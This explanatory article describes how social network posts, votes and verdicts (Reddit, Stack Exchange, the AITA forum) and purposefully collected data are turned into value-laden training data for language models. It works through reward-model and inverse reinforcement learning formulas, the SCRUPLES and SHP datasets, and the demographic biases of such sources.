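# Collecting training data that encodes values: social network data and purposeful data collection

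## What does it mean for training data to encode values?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from training data, most of which began as text that people wrote. That text contains grammar and facts, but also opinions about how people should behave, such as that cancelling on a friend at the last minute is rude or that a doctor may never lie to a patient. Training data encodes values when training on it shifts which actions, people or outcomes the model favours in its answers, whether or not anyone intended the shift.

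Developers have two broad sources for such data. Social network data consists of the posts, comments, votes and other traces that people leave, for their own purposes, on platforms such as Reddit or X. Purposeful data is produced to train or test a system. It may be elicited, meaning that recruited people gave their judgments, preferences or principles on request. It may also be authored, meaning that people or a model wrote it to express target values, which the developers had chosen beforehand.

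### Where value data enters training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model starts with random internal numbers and works through a huge corpus. An optimiser adjusts those numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of one openly published model family. Its pretraining corpus contained 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 76 percent of them came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. No one marks this text as right or wrong. Social network data mostly enters at this stage, either within a general web crawl or as a separate source. For example, Reddit supplied 11.9 percent of the about 60 billion tokens used for the small research models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026).

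Continued pretraining, or midtraining, continues next-word prediction on a smaller, selected corpus. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Developers mostly use this stage to improve a model's skills, and *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a mathematics and search model, equates midtraining with "capability-oriented continued pre-training". But developers can equally use the stage to train on authored data, such as synthetic documents, which a model generates in the style of ordinary web pages or books.

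Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with example prompts and replies for the model to imitate. Next comes preference data, which consists of pairs of replies to the same prompt with the better one marked. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who has to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred reply advises the student to apologize, explain and propose a new date. The rejected one advises the student to tell the professor they were busy. The pair teaches courtesy, or perhaps deference to teachers, without naming either.

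Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher while it stays close to its earlier behaviour. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the pairs. Elicited and authored data mostly enter in post-training, partly because these datasets are small. Ettinger and colleagues warn that a small source, however valuable, may make no difference in pretraining.

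A dataset can carry values unrelated to its purpose. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) trained small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two popular sets of example answers, both made to teach instruction-following. At intervals during training, it asked each model 550 value-laden questions and had another model classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. On immigration, training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a machine-generated set of tasks, barely changed the share of neutral answers and raised the share of supporting ones by 15 points.

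Standard preference data then changed these stances much less, apparently because the chosen and rejected replies differed more in style than in opinion. Bhatia and colleagues describe this later change as minimal to none, but that understates some of their results. On climate change, support rose by 20 to 27 points under two of the three methods they tried. They did not measure what pretraining had contributed.

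### Text, judgments and behaviour

Some training data expresses values in its text, as a novel or an angry comment does. Other data states a judgment outright, such as "she was in the wrong" or a rating of 2 out of 5. A third kind records what people did, which is evidence of what they value but has to be interpreted.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the best-known method for that interpretation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and looks for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Since people are inconsistent, the usual model of their choices has noise in it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this form, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

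P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the option she values more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost never picks the option she values less.

Suppose Dana has promised to feed her neighbour Tom's cat over the weekend, and on Friday a friend offers her a ticket to a concert in another city. Suppose also that keeping the promise is worth 2 to her and the concert is worth 1. With β = 1, the chance that she stays is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 7.39 / 10.11, about 73 percent. With β = 3, it is 95 percent.

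An observer who sees Dana keep such promises 73 times in 100 can try to work backwards to how much she cares. If he assumes β = 1, he infers a gap of 1 between the values of the two options. If he assumes β = 3, he infers a gap of a third from the same record and concludes that she hardly minds either way. He cannot tell from the record alone which β is right. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly damaging to the inferred reward, which is roughly what one would expect, since the observer then reads slips as preferences. The observer also cannot find absolute values, because adding ten to the values of both options leaves every probability unchanged.

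Preference data fits the same formula. With two options and β = 1, it becomes the formula that developers commonly use to train reward models, where the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the replies' scores. So a click by an annotator (someone paid to label, rate or write training examples) is behaviour too. Jeon and colleagues stress that any such inference needs the set of options the person was choosing from. An annotator chooses between two replies on the screen, but when a forum user upvotes a comment, the observer has to guess what the options were. She may have compared it with the other comments, or only with scrolling on.

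### What "Data for IRL" requires

The forum post *Data for IRL*, a summary of a summer research project, addresses the data side of this directly. It begins with data from which IRL cannot recover values at all. If a cautious person takes a safe option with a lower expected payoff, and the algorithm knows nothing of her caution, it will infer that she likes the safe option better. If a traveller takes the long road because she has never heard of the shortcut, it may infer that something on the long road attracts her. Records can also stop before the goal comes into view, or omit a feature that explains everything. In one toy world an agent must fetch a key before it can open a chest; when the records did not show who held the key, a common IRL algorithm wrongly placed some reward along the path. (A variant of the algorithm coped much better with that case.)

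The post then derives requirements for the data from the nature of human values. Values depend on context, so the data should cover many contexts. They also change, so new data is needed continually. People also act from social pressure, temptation or manipulation, and a learner needs more data and a better model of human decisions to distinguish these influences from values. Because people differ, the data should come from many people with diverse values, but people also have enough in common that data about others helps in learning one person's values. The author calls this half of the post armchair reasoning.

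The post only briefly discusses where to get such data. The author writes that scraping social media is tempting because it is easy, but that it would miss many other contexts in which people express values. The post does not discuss deliberate collection separately, but it comes up in the comments. One reader expects that modelling people well will probably need specialised data in the form of human feedback, and adds that nobody can specify that data before knowing what the AI should do. Another commenter doubts that context is a crucial obstacle. He thinks the hard problems are that people plan badly and know less than the AI, and he expects preference comparisons to work better than IRL. The author agrees about the hard problems.

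By the post's own list, social network data has more advantages than that one sentence suggests. A great many people produce it every day. The greater problem is missing features, since a thread about a quarrel usually gives only one party's account. A researcher who recruits people can choose the contexts and fill in the missing facts. But the participants are usually answering about a hypothetical case, and people do not always do what they say one should.

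### Who decides what the data teaches

Building a value dataset involves three choices: who supplies the situations, who supplies the judgments, and who decides what counts as correct. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documentation of six model families with similar questions. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the situations came mainly from customers' prompts, and about 40 contractors ranked the replies. The researchers acknowledged that the objectives reflected their own preferences and, by proxy, OpenAI's. For an early version of Claude, Anthropic let crowdworkers write the prompts and pick the better reply, largely based on their own understanding of "helpful" and "harmless". Later documentation of both families gives far less detail.

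Dana's weekend shows how much these choices matter. Suppose she went to the concert, paid a teenager in the building to feed the cat, and told Tom afterwards, and he is furious.

Dana describes the quarrel on AITA, the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where users post a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. The raw thread holds her account and 200 comments, including jokes, a story about a lost cat, and a long argument over whether the teenager had Tom's key. A vote count reduces the thread to "140 against Dana, 60 for her". A developer may keep that 70/30 split as a label distribution, or keep only the majority verdict, which discards the 60 votes for her.

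A research team might instead give a recruited person a three-sentence summary and ask how acceptable Dana's conduct was, from 1 to 5. The summary doesn't mention the key, and the person answers 2. Finally, a company might have a writer compose an ideal reply, following a guideline to avoid judging anyone's character and to suggest practical ways to make amends. The writer acknowledges that Dana took care of the cat, points out that Tom had trusted her in particular with his home, and suggests that she apologise for not asking first.

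| Form | Situation from | Judgment from | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw thread | Dana | The commenters | Nobody has decided |
| Vote count | Dana | The voters | Whoever turns votes into a label |
| Rating | The writer of the summary | The recruited person | Whoever set the question and scale |
| Guideline answer | The company | The writer, within limits | The authors of the guideline |

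### Descriptive and prescriptive data

The vote count and the rating are descriptive data because they record what certain people judge to be right. The guideline answer is prescriptive because it states what the system should treat as right. Descriptive data fail if they misreport those people's judgments, but a prescriptive text can match its guideline perfectly and still train the system to accept something that many people reject.

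In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 95 papers, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction between projects that write detailed rules so that annotators will agree and projects that invite annotators to use their own judgment. Several projects with prescriptive guidelines still found low agreement. Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state which approach they are following, which helps others interpret disagreement. Under strict rules, disagreement suggests that the rules are unclear or that someone misapplied them, but when annotators are free to judge for themselves, it may be what the dataset was meant to capture.

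Data that describes people's judgments can become prescriptive when a developer trains a model on it. "Seventy percent of voters faulted Dana" is a fact about a forum. When a developer trains an assistant to tell people like Dana that they were wrong, the majority view in one thread becomes a norm, even if nobody on the team decided that it should. In its PALMS project, OpenAI openly decided which values a model should follow, then trained it on a small set of texts written to express them.

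Most real systems combine social network data with data collected on purpose. Kirk and colleagues note that when developers learn from social media votes, users become raters without knowing it, and some of the same projects also hire crowdworkers. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's early reward models trained first on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on paid workers' choices. Delphi, a model that answered everyday moral questions, combined situations from social networks with crowdworkers' judgments. A single document can also mix the two. In the midtraining corpus that Ettinger and colleagues describe, 5.9 percent of the 100 billion tokens are synthetic question-and-answer items, which a model produced by reworking Reddit users' writing into a form that suited the developers.

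## How are posts, votes and verdicts turned into training data?

A developer could train a model on the text of Dana's thread, use the votes to rank one comment above another, or count how many commenters found her in the wrong. The developer might also try to infer what people value from their behaviour around the thread, such as likes and follows.

### Raw text, and the votes that select it

OpenAI used Reddit votes to select the training text for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Radford, Wu and colleagues (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*) wanted a large and varied corpus, but they found that Common Crawl contained a lot of unintelligible text, and checking pages by hand would have cost too much. They therefore collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping a page if its link had at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. Because a Reddit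 score starts at 1, two net upvotes were enough.

This gave them 45 million links. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, which they called WebText. WebText contained the linked pages but not the Reddit discussions about them, so Reddit users influenced GPT-2 mainly through their choice of topics and sources. Radford and colleagues took karma as a rough sign that people had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", which is not the same as agreeing with it.

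Recent open corpora come with little information about their forum text. Ettinger and colleagues list six sources for Olmo 3's pretraining data: Common Crawl, academic PDFs (13.6 percent), code (6.9 percent), and small amounts of mathematical web pages, scientific papers and encyclopedias. Forums aren't listed separately, so any forum threads must be mostly in the Common Crawl portion. The team sorted those web pages into 24 topics but not by format, so a forum argument about an election is grouped with a newspaper report on it. Readers therefore can't work out the forum share from these figures. *Organize the Web* (2025) describes this as a general problem. Open research mostly relies on Common Crawl, and although developers often add chosen sites such as StackOverflow, these additions are comparatively small and reveal little about the rest.

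Reddit also still helps to select pages, though less directly than it did for WebText. Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to score web pages for quality, using a sample of ordinary web pages as examples of poor text. Their examples of good text were three collections of chatbot-style text and ELI5, a dataset that Facebook researchers built from Reddit questions and answers. They used the scores to decide which pages to keep and which to repeat, so a page is more likely to enter the corpus if it resembles a good Reddit explanation.

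Next-word training gives no special weight to a thread's popular comments, however the thread got into the training data. A model trained on Dana's thread learns what sort of comment tends to follow such a story, and each word of a comment that everyone downvoted counts as much as each word of the most popular one.

### Votes as preferences

Votes can also be used as preference data. Careful human comparisons are expensive, and datasets of them often hold only thousands or tens of thousands of pairs. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a stage called preference-model pretraining, in which a reward model learns from millions of pairs built from public websites before it learns from the human comparisons.

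Most of their pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where the person asking can also mark one answer as accepted. They scored each answer as follows:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote total scored −1. Other scores were logarithmic, so each further point took about twice as many votes. An answer with 3 upvotes scored 2, one with 7 scored 3, and one with 100 scored 7. Acceptance by the asker added one point, so an accepted answer with 3 upvotes also scored 3. The researchers then paired answers to the same question that had different scores and marked the higher-scoring one as better. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes could not form a pair because both scored 7. The process produced 5.8 million training pairs.

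For Reddit, they used a simpler rule. They took two comment chains under the same post that differed only in the last comment, and preferred the one whose last comment had more upvotes. This gave 1.1 million pairs from forums they believed had good data, including r/changemyview, r/relationship_advice and r/philosophy. They left out AITA because it overlapped with one of their ethics tests. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism.

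With only 500 pairs of final training data, models above roughly a billion parameters did significantly better on a mix of summarisation, common-sense and ethics tests if they had first trained on the website pairs. Smaller models did not benefit, and the larger ones gained less with 5,000 final pairs.

Two of the details bear on values. First, rankings transferred less well than simpler labels. When the researchers replaced each "A beats B" with two separate statements, that A is good and that B is bad, average accuracy at 500 pairs rose by about 5 percentage points. They suspect that a model that has learned one community's ranking must partly unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently. Second, training on the votes transferred poorly, often worse than skipping the stage, unless the model was also trained to predict the text of the better comment. They guess that a model trained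 only on votes picks up trivial features such as length.

A simple count of upvotes has another weakness. Early comments are on display for longer, so they collect more votes whatever their merits. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (2023), or SHP, deals with this by using the time of each comment. If comment A appeared after comment B and still has the higher score, SHP records that readers preferred A. If the earlier comment has the higher score, SHP drops the pair, since the head start might explain the difference. (One line of the documentation gives the order the wrong way round, but the time field published with each pair confirms that the preferred comment is the later one.)

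SHP contains 385,563 such pairs from 18 forums. The Stanford team required a score of at least 10 for the post and 2 for each comment, and excluded edited posts and comments by moderators or by the person who had asked. They chose forums such as r/askculinary and r/legaladvice, where they expected readers to reward helpful answers with some objective basis, so the label is meant to measure helpfulness. But 41,646 pairs come from r/changemyview, where people argue about politics, morals and other topics, and it is hard to tell whether voters there found a comment helpful or shared the commenter's values.

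A language model fine-tuned on SHP picked the preferred comment 72 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model trained on one forum did poorly on unrelated ones. The successor dataset, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange and is listed as having between one and ten million examples.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose Dana also goes to an advice forum and asks how to make peace with Tom. At nine someone replies, "He'll get over it." At eleven someone else suggests that she apologise for not asking him first and offer to feed the cat next time. By evening the first reply has a score of 12 and the second has 40. The later reply scored higher, so SHP's rule turns them into a pair.

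A reward model reads Dana's post with each reply and gives each a score, r. The usual reward-model formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, then gives the probability that readers prefer the better reply:

P(better reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_worse − r_better))

The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is large when the model gave the readers' actual choice a low chance:

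loss = log(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better))

If the untrained reward model scores the apology 0.2 and "He'll get over it" 0.8, its predicted probability that readers prefer the apology is 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)), or 35 percent, and the loss is 1.04. The optimiser changes the model's internal numbers to raise the apology's score and lower the other. It pushes each score with a strength of 1 minus the probability, here 0.65. If the scores later reach 1.1 and 0.1, the probability is 73 percent, the loss is 0.31 and the push has fallen to 0.27. The push shrinks further as the gap widens, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes it.

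The formula uses only which vote total is higher, so a score of 40 against 12 trains the model exactly as 13 against 12 would. The training pair doesn't record that some readers liked "He'll get over it".

Pairs with wider vote margins sometimes make better training data. The Stanford team found that a model predicted cooking-forum votes better after training only on pairs where one comment had two or more times the other's score, at least on test pairs that were not lopsided themselves. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sorted Stack Exchange pairs into four groups by margin and got broadly similar results from each. The findings are compatible because the Stanford team tested on more Reddit votes, while Wang and colleagues tested mainly on preferences between chatbot answers.

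### What the votes teach

*WorldPM* is a larger successor to preference-model pretraining, and its results suggest that votes mostly teach a model to recognise a competent answer. Wang and colleagues first trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different site. On a test of which chatbot reply human users had preferred, the Stack Exchange version was right 62.8 percent of the time, the Quora version 60.2 percent and the Reddit version 55.1 percent, not far above guessing. They labelled the pairs by net votes without accounting for time, which may have hurt the results.

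They then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting replies with planted errors or irrelevant content. The largest also improved at picking correct answers in mathematics and programming. But more data did not improve agreement with people's subjective preferences. The researchers suspect that people want different things from a reply, and that some raters favour long or heavily formatted ones.

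The model also used length as a shortcut during training. Early on, it correctly predicted the voters' choice in about 82 percent of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but in only 57 percent of those where they preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy on the second group slowly caught up as training went on.

Wang and colleagues trained a model only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site, and it predicted the chatbot users' preferences as well as the model trained on the whole network did. They conclude that human preferences transfer across subjects. It seems more likely that people who vote on proofs and people who rate chatbots both reward clear, correct answers. If so, such votes may contain very little about moral questions like how Dana should treat Tom.

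Forum votes are still useful as a starting point. A 7-billion-parameter model trained first on forum votes and then on about 7,000 expert comparisons reached 86.6 percent accuracy on one test of flawed replies, compared with 78.9 percent without the forum votes. Training on the votes first raised agreement with human users only from 63.3 to 64.9 percent.

### Verdicts as labels

Unlike upvotes, AITA comments contain an explicit moral judgment. Commenters open with a standard abbreviation, such as YTA for "you're the asshole" or NTA for "not the asshole". *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) turned these judgments into a dataset called ANECDOTES.

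The researchers began with an archive of posts from November 2018 to April 2019 and used fixed rules to discard deleted posts, moderators' notices and very short texts. People on AITA often edit their story after reading the replies, and an edit that concedes the point would reveal the verdict. The researchers therefore used the original wording, which a bot on the forum preserves, and dropped any story whose original wording they could not find.

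Next they looked for verdicts, but only in top-level comments, which reply directly to the story. A reply to another comment may be about that comment, and its writer has just read someone else's opinion. They used a program to search each comment for the abbreviations and their common variants, and applied further rules when it found more than one. They then counted the people who gave each verdict, ignoring the comments' upvotes.

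To check the program, the researchers labelled 625 comments by hand. When it recorded "author is wrong", it was right 91 percent of the time. It did worst on requests for more information, missing about a fifth of them.

The finished dataset has 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgments. The median story has 8 judgments and the mean is about 19, because some stories attracted enormous threads. In the development set, which the researchers kept aside for tuning, the individual judgments divided as follows:

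| Verdict | Abbreviation | Share of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else is wrong | NTA | 54.4% |
| The author is wrong | YTA | 29.8% |
| Nobody is wrong | NAH | 8.9% |
| Everybody is wrong | ESH | 4.8% |
| More information needed | INFO | 2.1% |

In one story, a man shut the door on a salesperson before the salesperson could speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven commenters sided with the man. Commenters disagreed about many other stories. Lourie and colleagues treat such disagreement as a fact about the community, not as an error to remove, so they have a model predict the whole distribution of labels. For Dana's thread, that distribution is 70 percent against her and 30 percent for her.

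### Telling a divided forum from an unsure model

Predicting shares creates a further difficulty, because an ordinary classifier outputs the same 50 percent probability that a commenter will blame Dana in two different situations. The evidence may suggest that the forum will split evenly, or it may suggest that nearly all commenters will agree without showing which side they will take.

Lourie and colleagues change the last step of the model so that it outputs a positive number α for each verdict. These numbers work like imaginary votes that the model has counted before seeing any real ones. Their proportions give the expected shares, and their total reflects how sure the model is of those shares. With A as the total of the αs, the chance that the next commenter gives verdict j, after n real judgments of which y_j were for j, is:

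P(next verdict is j) = (α_j + y_j) / (A + n)

If there are only two verdicts, for Dana and against her, the model starts at 50 percent against her whether it outputs 50 and 50 or 0.5 and 0.5. One judgment against her moves that figure to 51/101, or 50.5 percent, in the first case and to 1.5/2, or 75 percent, in the second.

The two outputs therefore predict very different threads:

| Model's output | Chance that ten commenters split 5–5 | Chance that all ten blame Dana |
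|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 23.5% | 0.15% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 6.1% | 17.6% |

Multiplying such probabilities over all the judgments on a story, and allowing for the different orders in which they could arrive, gives the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood:

P(counts) = [N! Γ(A) / Γ(N + A)] × ∏ⱼ [Γ(Yⱼ + αⱼ) / (Yⱼ! Γ(αⱼ))]

N is the number of judgments on the story, Yⱼ is the number for verdict j, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Training adjusts the model to make the observed counts more probable. The penalty is large if the model outputs 50 and 50 for a story whose judgments are unanimous, or if it confidently predicts unanimity and the forum splits.

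### How well could any model do?

Human performance is a poor benchmark for this task, because one person can give a verdict but can hardly say what percentage of a forum would agree. Lourie and colleagues instead imagine an oracle that knows the true probability of each verdict for every story. Even the oracle cannot score perfectly, because it does not know what each commenter will say. They measure error by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the verdicts people actually gave. The oracle's expected cross-entropy is 0.61 for a story that divides people 70 to 30, and 0 for a story on which everyone agrees.

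The true probabilities are unknown, because eight commenters can agree on a story even if the whole forum would not. The researchers therefore fit one Dirichlet distribution to all the tallies, which captures how divided AITA stories usually are. For each story, they combine this distribution with the story's own tally to get a range of plausible true probabilities, and average the oracle's loss over that range. In simulations where they knew the right answer, the estimate was off by 0.1 percent for data like the ANECDOTES, and by 1.1 percent when each case had only three judgments. The method treats judgments as independent, which is doubtful because commenters can read earlier replies.

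The models tested were BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), language models that are tiny by current standards. The test set results include cross-entropy, where lower is better, and macro F1, where higher is better. Macro F1 measures how well a model predicts each post's most common verdict, giving all five verdicts equal weight.

| Predictor | Cross-entropy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every verdict | 1.609 | n/a |
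| BERT | 1.086 | 0.216 |
| BERT with Dirichlet | 1.063 | 0.259 |
| RoBERTa | 1.046 | 0.305 |
| RoBERTa with Dirichlet | 1.030 | 0.302 |
| People | n/a | 0.490 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.742 | 0.707 |

Most of the drop from 1.609 to 1.030 could be achieved without reading the stories. A predictor that always gave the overall shares (54.4 percent, 29.8 percent and so on) would score about 1.13, although this figure is rough because it gives more weight to stories with many judgments. That score implies that the best model had covered only about a quarter of the distance from this baseline to the estimated optimum.

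The improvement over majority-vote training also seems to come more from the full tallies than from the Dirichlet method. On the development set, RoBERTa did equally well when the researchers kept the ordinary output and trained it on the observed vote shares. That version also had a better macro F1, 0.346 against 0.296. The Dirichlet method's contribution is a separate measure of how sure the model is.

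Lourie and colleagues think the main obstacle was following long, tangled stories, since the same models came close to human performance on the DILEMMAS, a companion dataset in which crowdworkers compared short actions.

### Likes, reposts and follows

A like has no stated verdict, so a developer would have to infer values from it, for instance with the formula Jeon and colleagues use for noisy choices. The simplest assumption is that people either like a post or scroll past it.

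Suppose 10,000 people saw one post and 200 liked it, while 500 people saw another and 50 liked it. The first post has four times as many likes, but only 2 percent of its viewers liked it, against 10 percent for the second. With β = 1, the formula gives the value of liking over scrolling as log(0.02/0.98), or −3.9, for the first post and log(0.10/0.90), or −2.2, for the second. The second post therefore scores higher despite having fewer likes. A developer who has like counts but not view counts cannot do this calculation. The platform may also have shown the posts to different kinds of people. SHP's timing rule partly addresses the same problem.

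The assumption also needs a β for each person. We learn little from a like by someone who likes nearly everything her friends post, but quite a lot from a like by someone who likes two posts a year. Other people's reactions affect the choice too. The Stanford team warn that a visibly high score attracts further upvotes.

Even with perfect records, the formula recovers only how much people valued pressing the button. Suppose somebody replies to Dana, "The cat has retained a lawyer," and 300 people upvote it because they enjoyed the joke. Some of them think Dana behaved badly and some think she did nothing wrong, but we can't tell from the upvotes who thinks which. The formula combines amusement, surprise, loyalty to a friend and moral approval into a single value, and a record of likes reveals at most the sum. A model trained to predict likes will learn what holds people's attention at least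 as readily as what they think is right.

Reposts and follows are even harder to interpret. People repost a statement to endorse it or to ridicule it, and both raise the repost count equally. A journalist may follow a politician she despises because her job requires it. The words someone adds to a repost can make their intent clear, but then the developer has to interpret text again.

### The case for using this source

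The most obvious advantage of social network data is scale. Wang and colleagues could assemble 15 million comparisons because people had already voted for their own reasons. The expert-annotated set they compared it with had about 7,000.

The situations are also real. Lourie and colleagues argue that both fiction and non-fiction give a distorted picture of the problems people meet, because writers leave out what seems too ordinary to mention. AITA is full of ordinary problems. One story in the dataset is about putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs, which few survey designers would think to ask about. The person asking usually has to live with the outcome, and includes the history and excuses that a three-sentence summary would cut.

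Commenters answer voluntarily and in their own words, without a five-point scale or instructions about which considerations count. If half of them think the missing key is what matters in Dana's case, they will argue about the key, even if a researcher wouldn't have thought to ask about it. A long AITA thread can also preserve the views of a minority of 60 people, along with their reasons. A paid project often buys only three or five judgments per case, and may select workers for agreeing with one another, as Lourie and colleagues did for the DILEMMAS.

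The last argument is about artefacts, accidental patterns that let a model guess the label without understanding the case. Paid workers who must write many examples quickly tend to leave them. Lourie and colleagues checked the ANECDOTES by training a classifier only on stylistic features such as punctuation. Its macro F1 was 0.162, compared with 0.161 for a predictor that ignored the stories, so style was almost no help in predicting the label. Style was also nearly useless on the DILEMMAS, where paid workers supplied the judgments but the descriptions of the actions still came from Reddit. The protection therefore seems to come from using situations that people wrote up for their own purposes, and a developer could keep it while asking somebody else to judge them.

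## Whose values does social network data carry, and how are they distorted?

An opinion about Dana can reach a training corpus only if someone who holds it uses Reddit, comes across her thread and decides to comment. Other users then vote on the comment, the site's ranking affects how many people see it, and a developer's filter may remove it. Each step favours some opinions over others, and applies only to those that remain after the earlier steps.

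### Who has an account, and who posts

Reddit overrepresents some groups of US adults. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 26 percent of US adults said they used Reddit, including about 40 percent of college graduates and 15 percent of people with a high school education or less. Men, adults under 30 and Democrats were also more likely to use it than women, older adults and Republicans.

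Younger adults and men are also more likely to use X. In a newer Pew Research Center survey of 5,511 US adults, run from January to June 2026, 31 percent of adults under 30 used X, compared with 7 percent of those aged 65 and over. The figures were 23 percent for men and 14 percent for women.

The political balance of X's users has shifted quickly. In 2023, 26 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans used it, counting independents who lean toward each party. The figures were 19 and 24 percent in 2025, and 19 and 20 percent in 2026. A developer who ran the same data collection script in 2023 and 2025 would have drawn on user bases that leaned in opposite directions.

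These surveys leave out everyone outside the United States, and they count people who only read. AITA's archive gives a rough idea of how few users supply the situations. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas* (2022), collected the 148,691 posts made there up to April 2020. The forum had over 3 million members when they wrote, or about one post for every twenty members, though it probably had fewer members in April 2020, so the true ratio was likely higher. Comments are far more common, and the same archive held 18.5 million of them. But Reddit doesn't attach the writer's age, education or country to a comment, so a developer can't easily reweight the comments to match a population.

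### What people bring to the forum

Nguyen and colleagues also sorted the AITA posts by topic. They used a program to group the posts into 70 clusters based on shared words. Several of the researchers then named the clusters and merged them into 47 topics, which covered about 94 percent of the posts. To check the names, they showed posts to 285 paid readers. On posts that the program had not been trained on, 82 percent of the readers' answers included at least one of the program's top two topics.

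Communication and relationships were the most common topics. Many posts were also about manners, such as whether the way someone did something was rude. No topic covered medical dilemmas. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because such dilemmas are rare in daily life. The forum's scope must also be a reason, since AITA is for non-violent conflicts that the poster has recently been through. A model trained on these posts will learn much less about decisions over a dying parent's treatment than about wedding invitations.

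The time of year also affects what people post about. On the last three days of 2019, posts about family and celebrations were more common than usual, and posts about school and driving were less common.

People who post also choose how to tell their stories. Nguyen and colleagues cite Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), who found that posters who used the first-person passive ("I was told to leave") were more likely to be told they were not at fault. The phrasing may win sympathy, but people who really did have something done to them would also write this way, so the correlation doesn't show whether the phrasing itself affected the judgments.

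Commenters then choose which posts to answer. Posts whose writers the forum judged to be in the wrong averaged 107.6 comments, against 79.4 for posts whose writers it cleared. A developer who trains on every comment therefore gives the average post of the first kind about 36 percent more weight.

Commenters may also raise a narrower range of moral concerns than the people who post the stories. Nguyen and colleagues counted words that a standard dictionary links to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In stories involving both family and religion, the posters often used words about loyalty as well as sanctity, while the top comments concentrated on sanctity. Some of this difference could be due to length, because a short comment has less room for moral words than a 400-word story.

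### How far communities differ

AITA is one forum among many thousands, and a developer who picks forums also picks values. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, measured the differences with a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz defines values as beliefs about desirable goals that apply across situations, guide people's choices and have an order of importance. He lists ten basic ones:

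| Value | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Success that shows competence by society's standards |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
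| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Conformity | Holding back from what would upset others or break social norms |
| Security | Safety and stability in society, relationships and oneself |

Borenstein and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 posts and comments from each of 11,616 subreddits (Reddit's forums), written between January and August 2022. One classifier estimated the probability that each text expressed each of ten values. If the probability was above 0.5, a second classifier rated the text's stance towards that value from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). They then averaged the results across each subreddit's texts to give it a relevance score and a stance score for each value.

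The classifiers were trained mostly on arguments and short scenarios, so the researchers checked them on Reddit text. Three annotators ranked texts by how closely each related to a value. Their rankings correlated with one another at 0.63 and with the classifier's at 0.51, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The scores can therefore be used as averages over many comments, but they are unreliable for any single comment.

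The researchers compared forums using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two forums have the same profile of scores. A subreddit and its closest match, by description or by shared users, averaged 0.81, compared with 0.64 for random pairs. This suggests that forums with similar subjects or members tend to have more similar values. Random pairs also score fairly high, partly because relevance scores can't be negative, which raises the similarity between any two profiles.

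Forums also differ in how much they discuss values. The subreddits with the strongest total value scores included r/changemyview and r/PoliticalDiscussion, while r/crystalgrowing and r/whatisthisfish scored near the bottom. A developer who samples helpful answers from the SHP preference dataset will therefore pick up much more moral argument from its r/changemyview pairs than from its cooking pairs.

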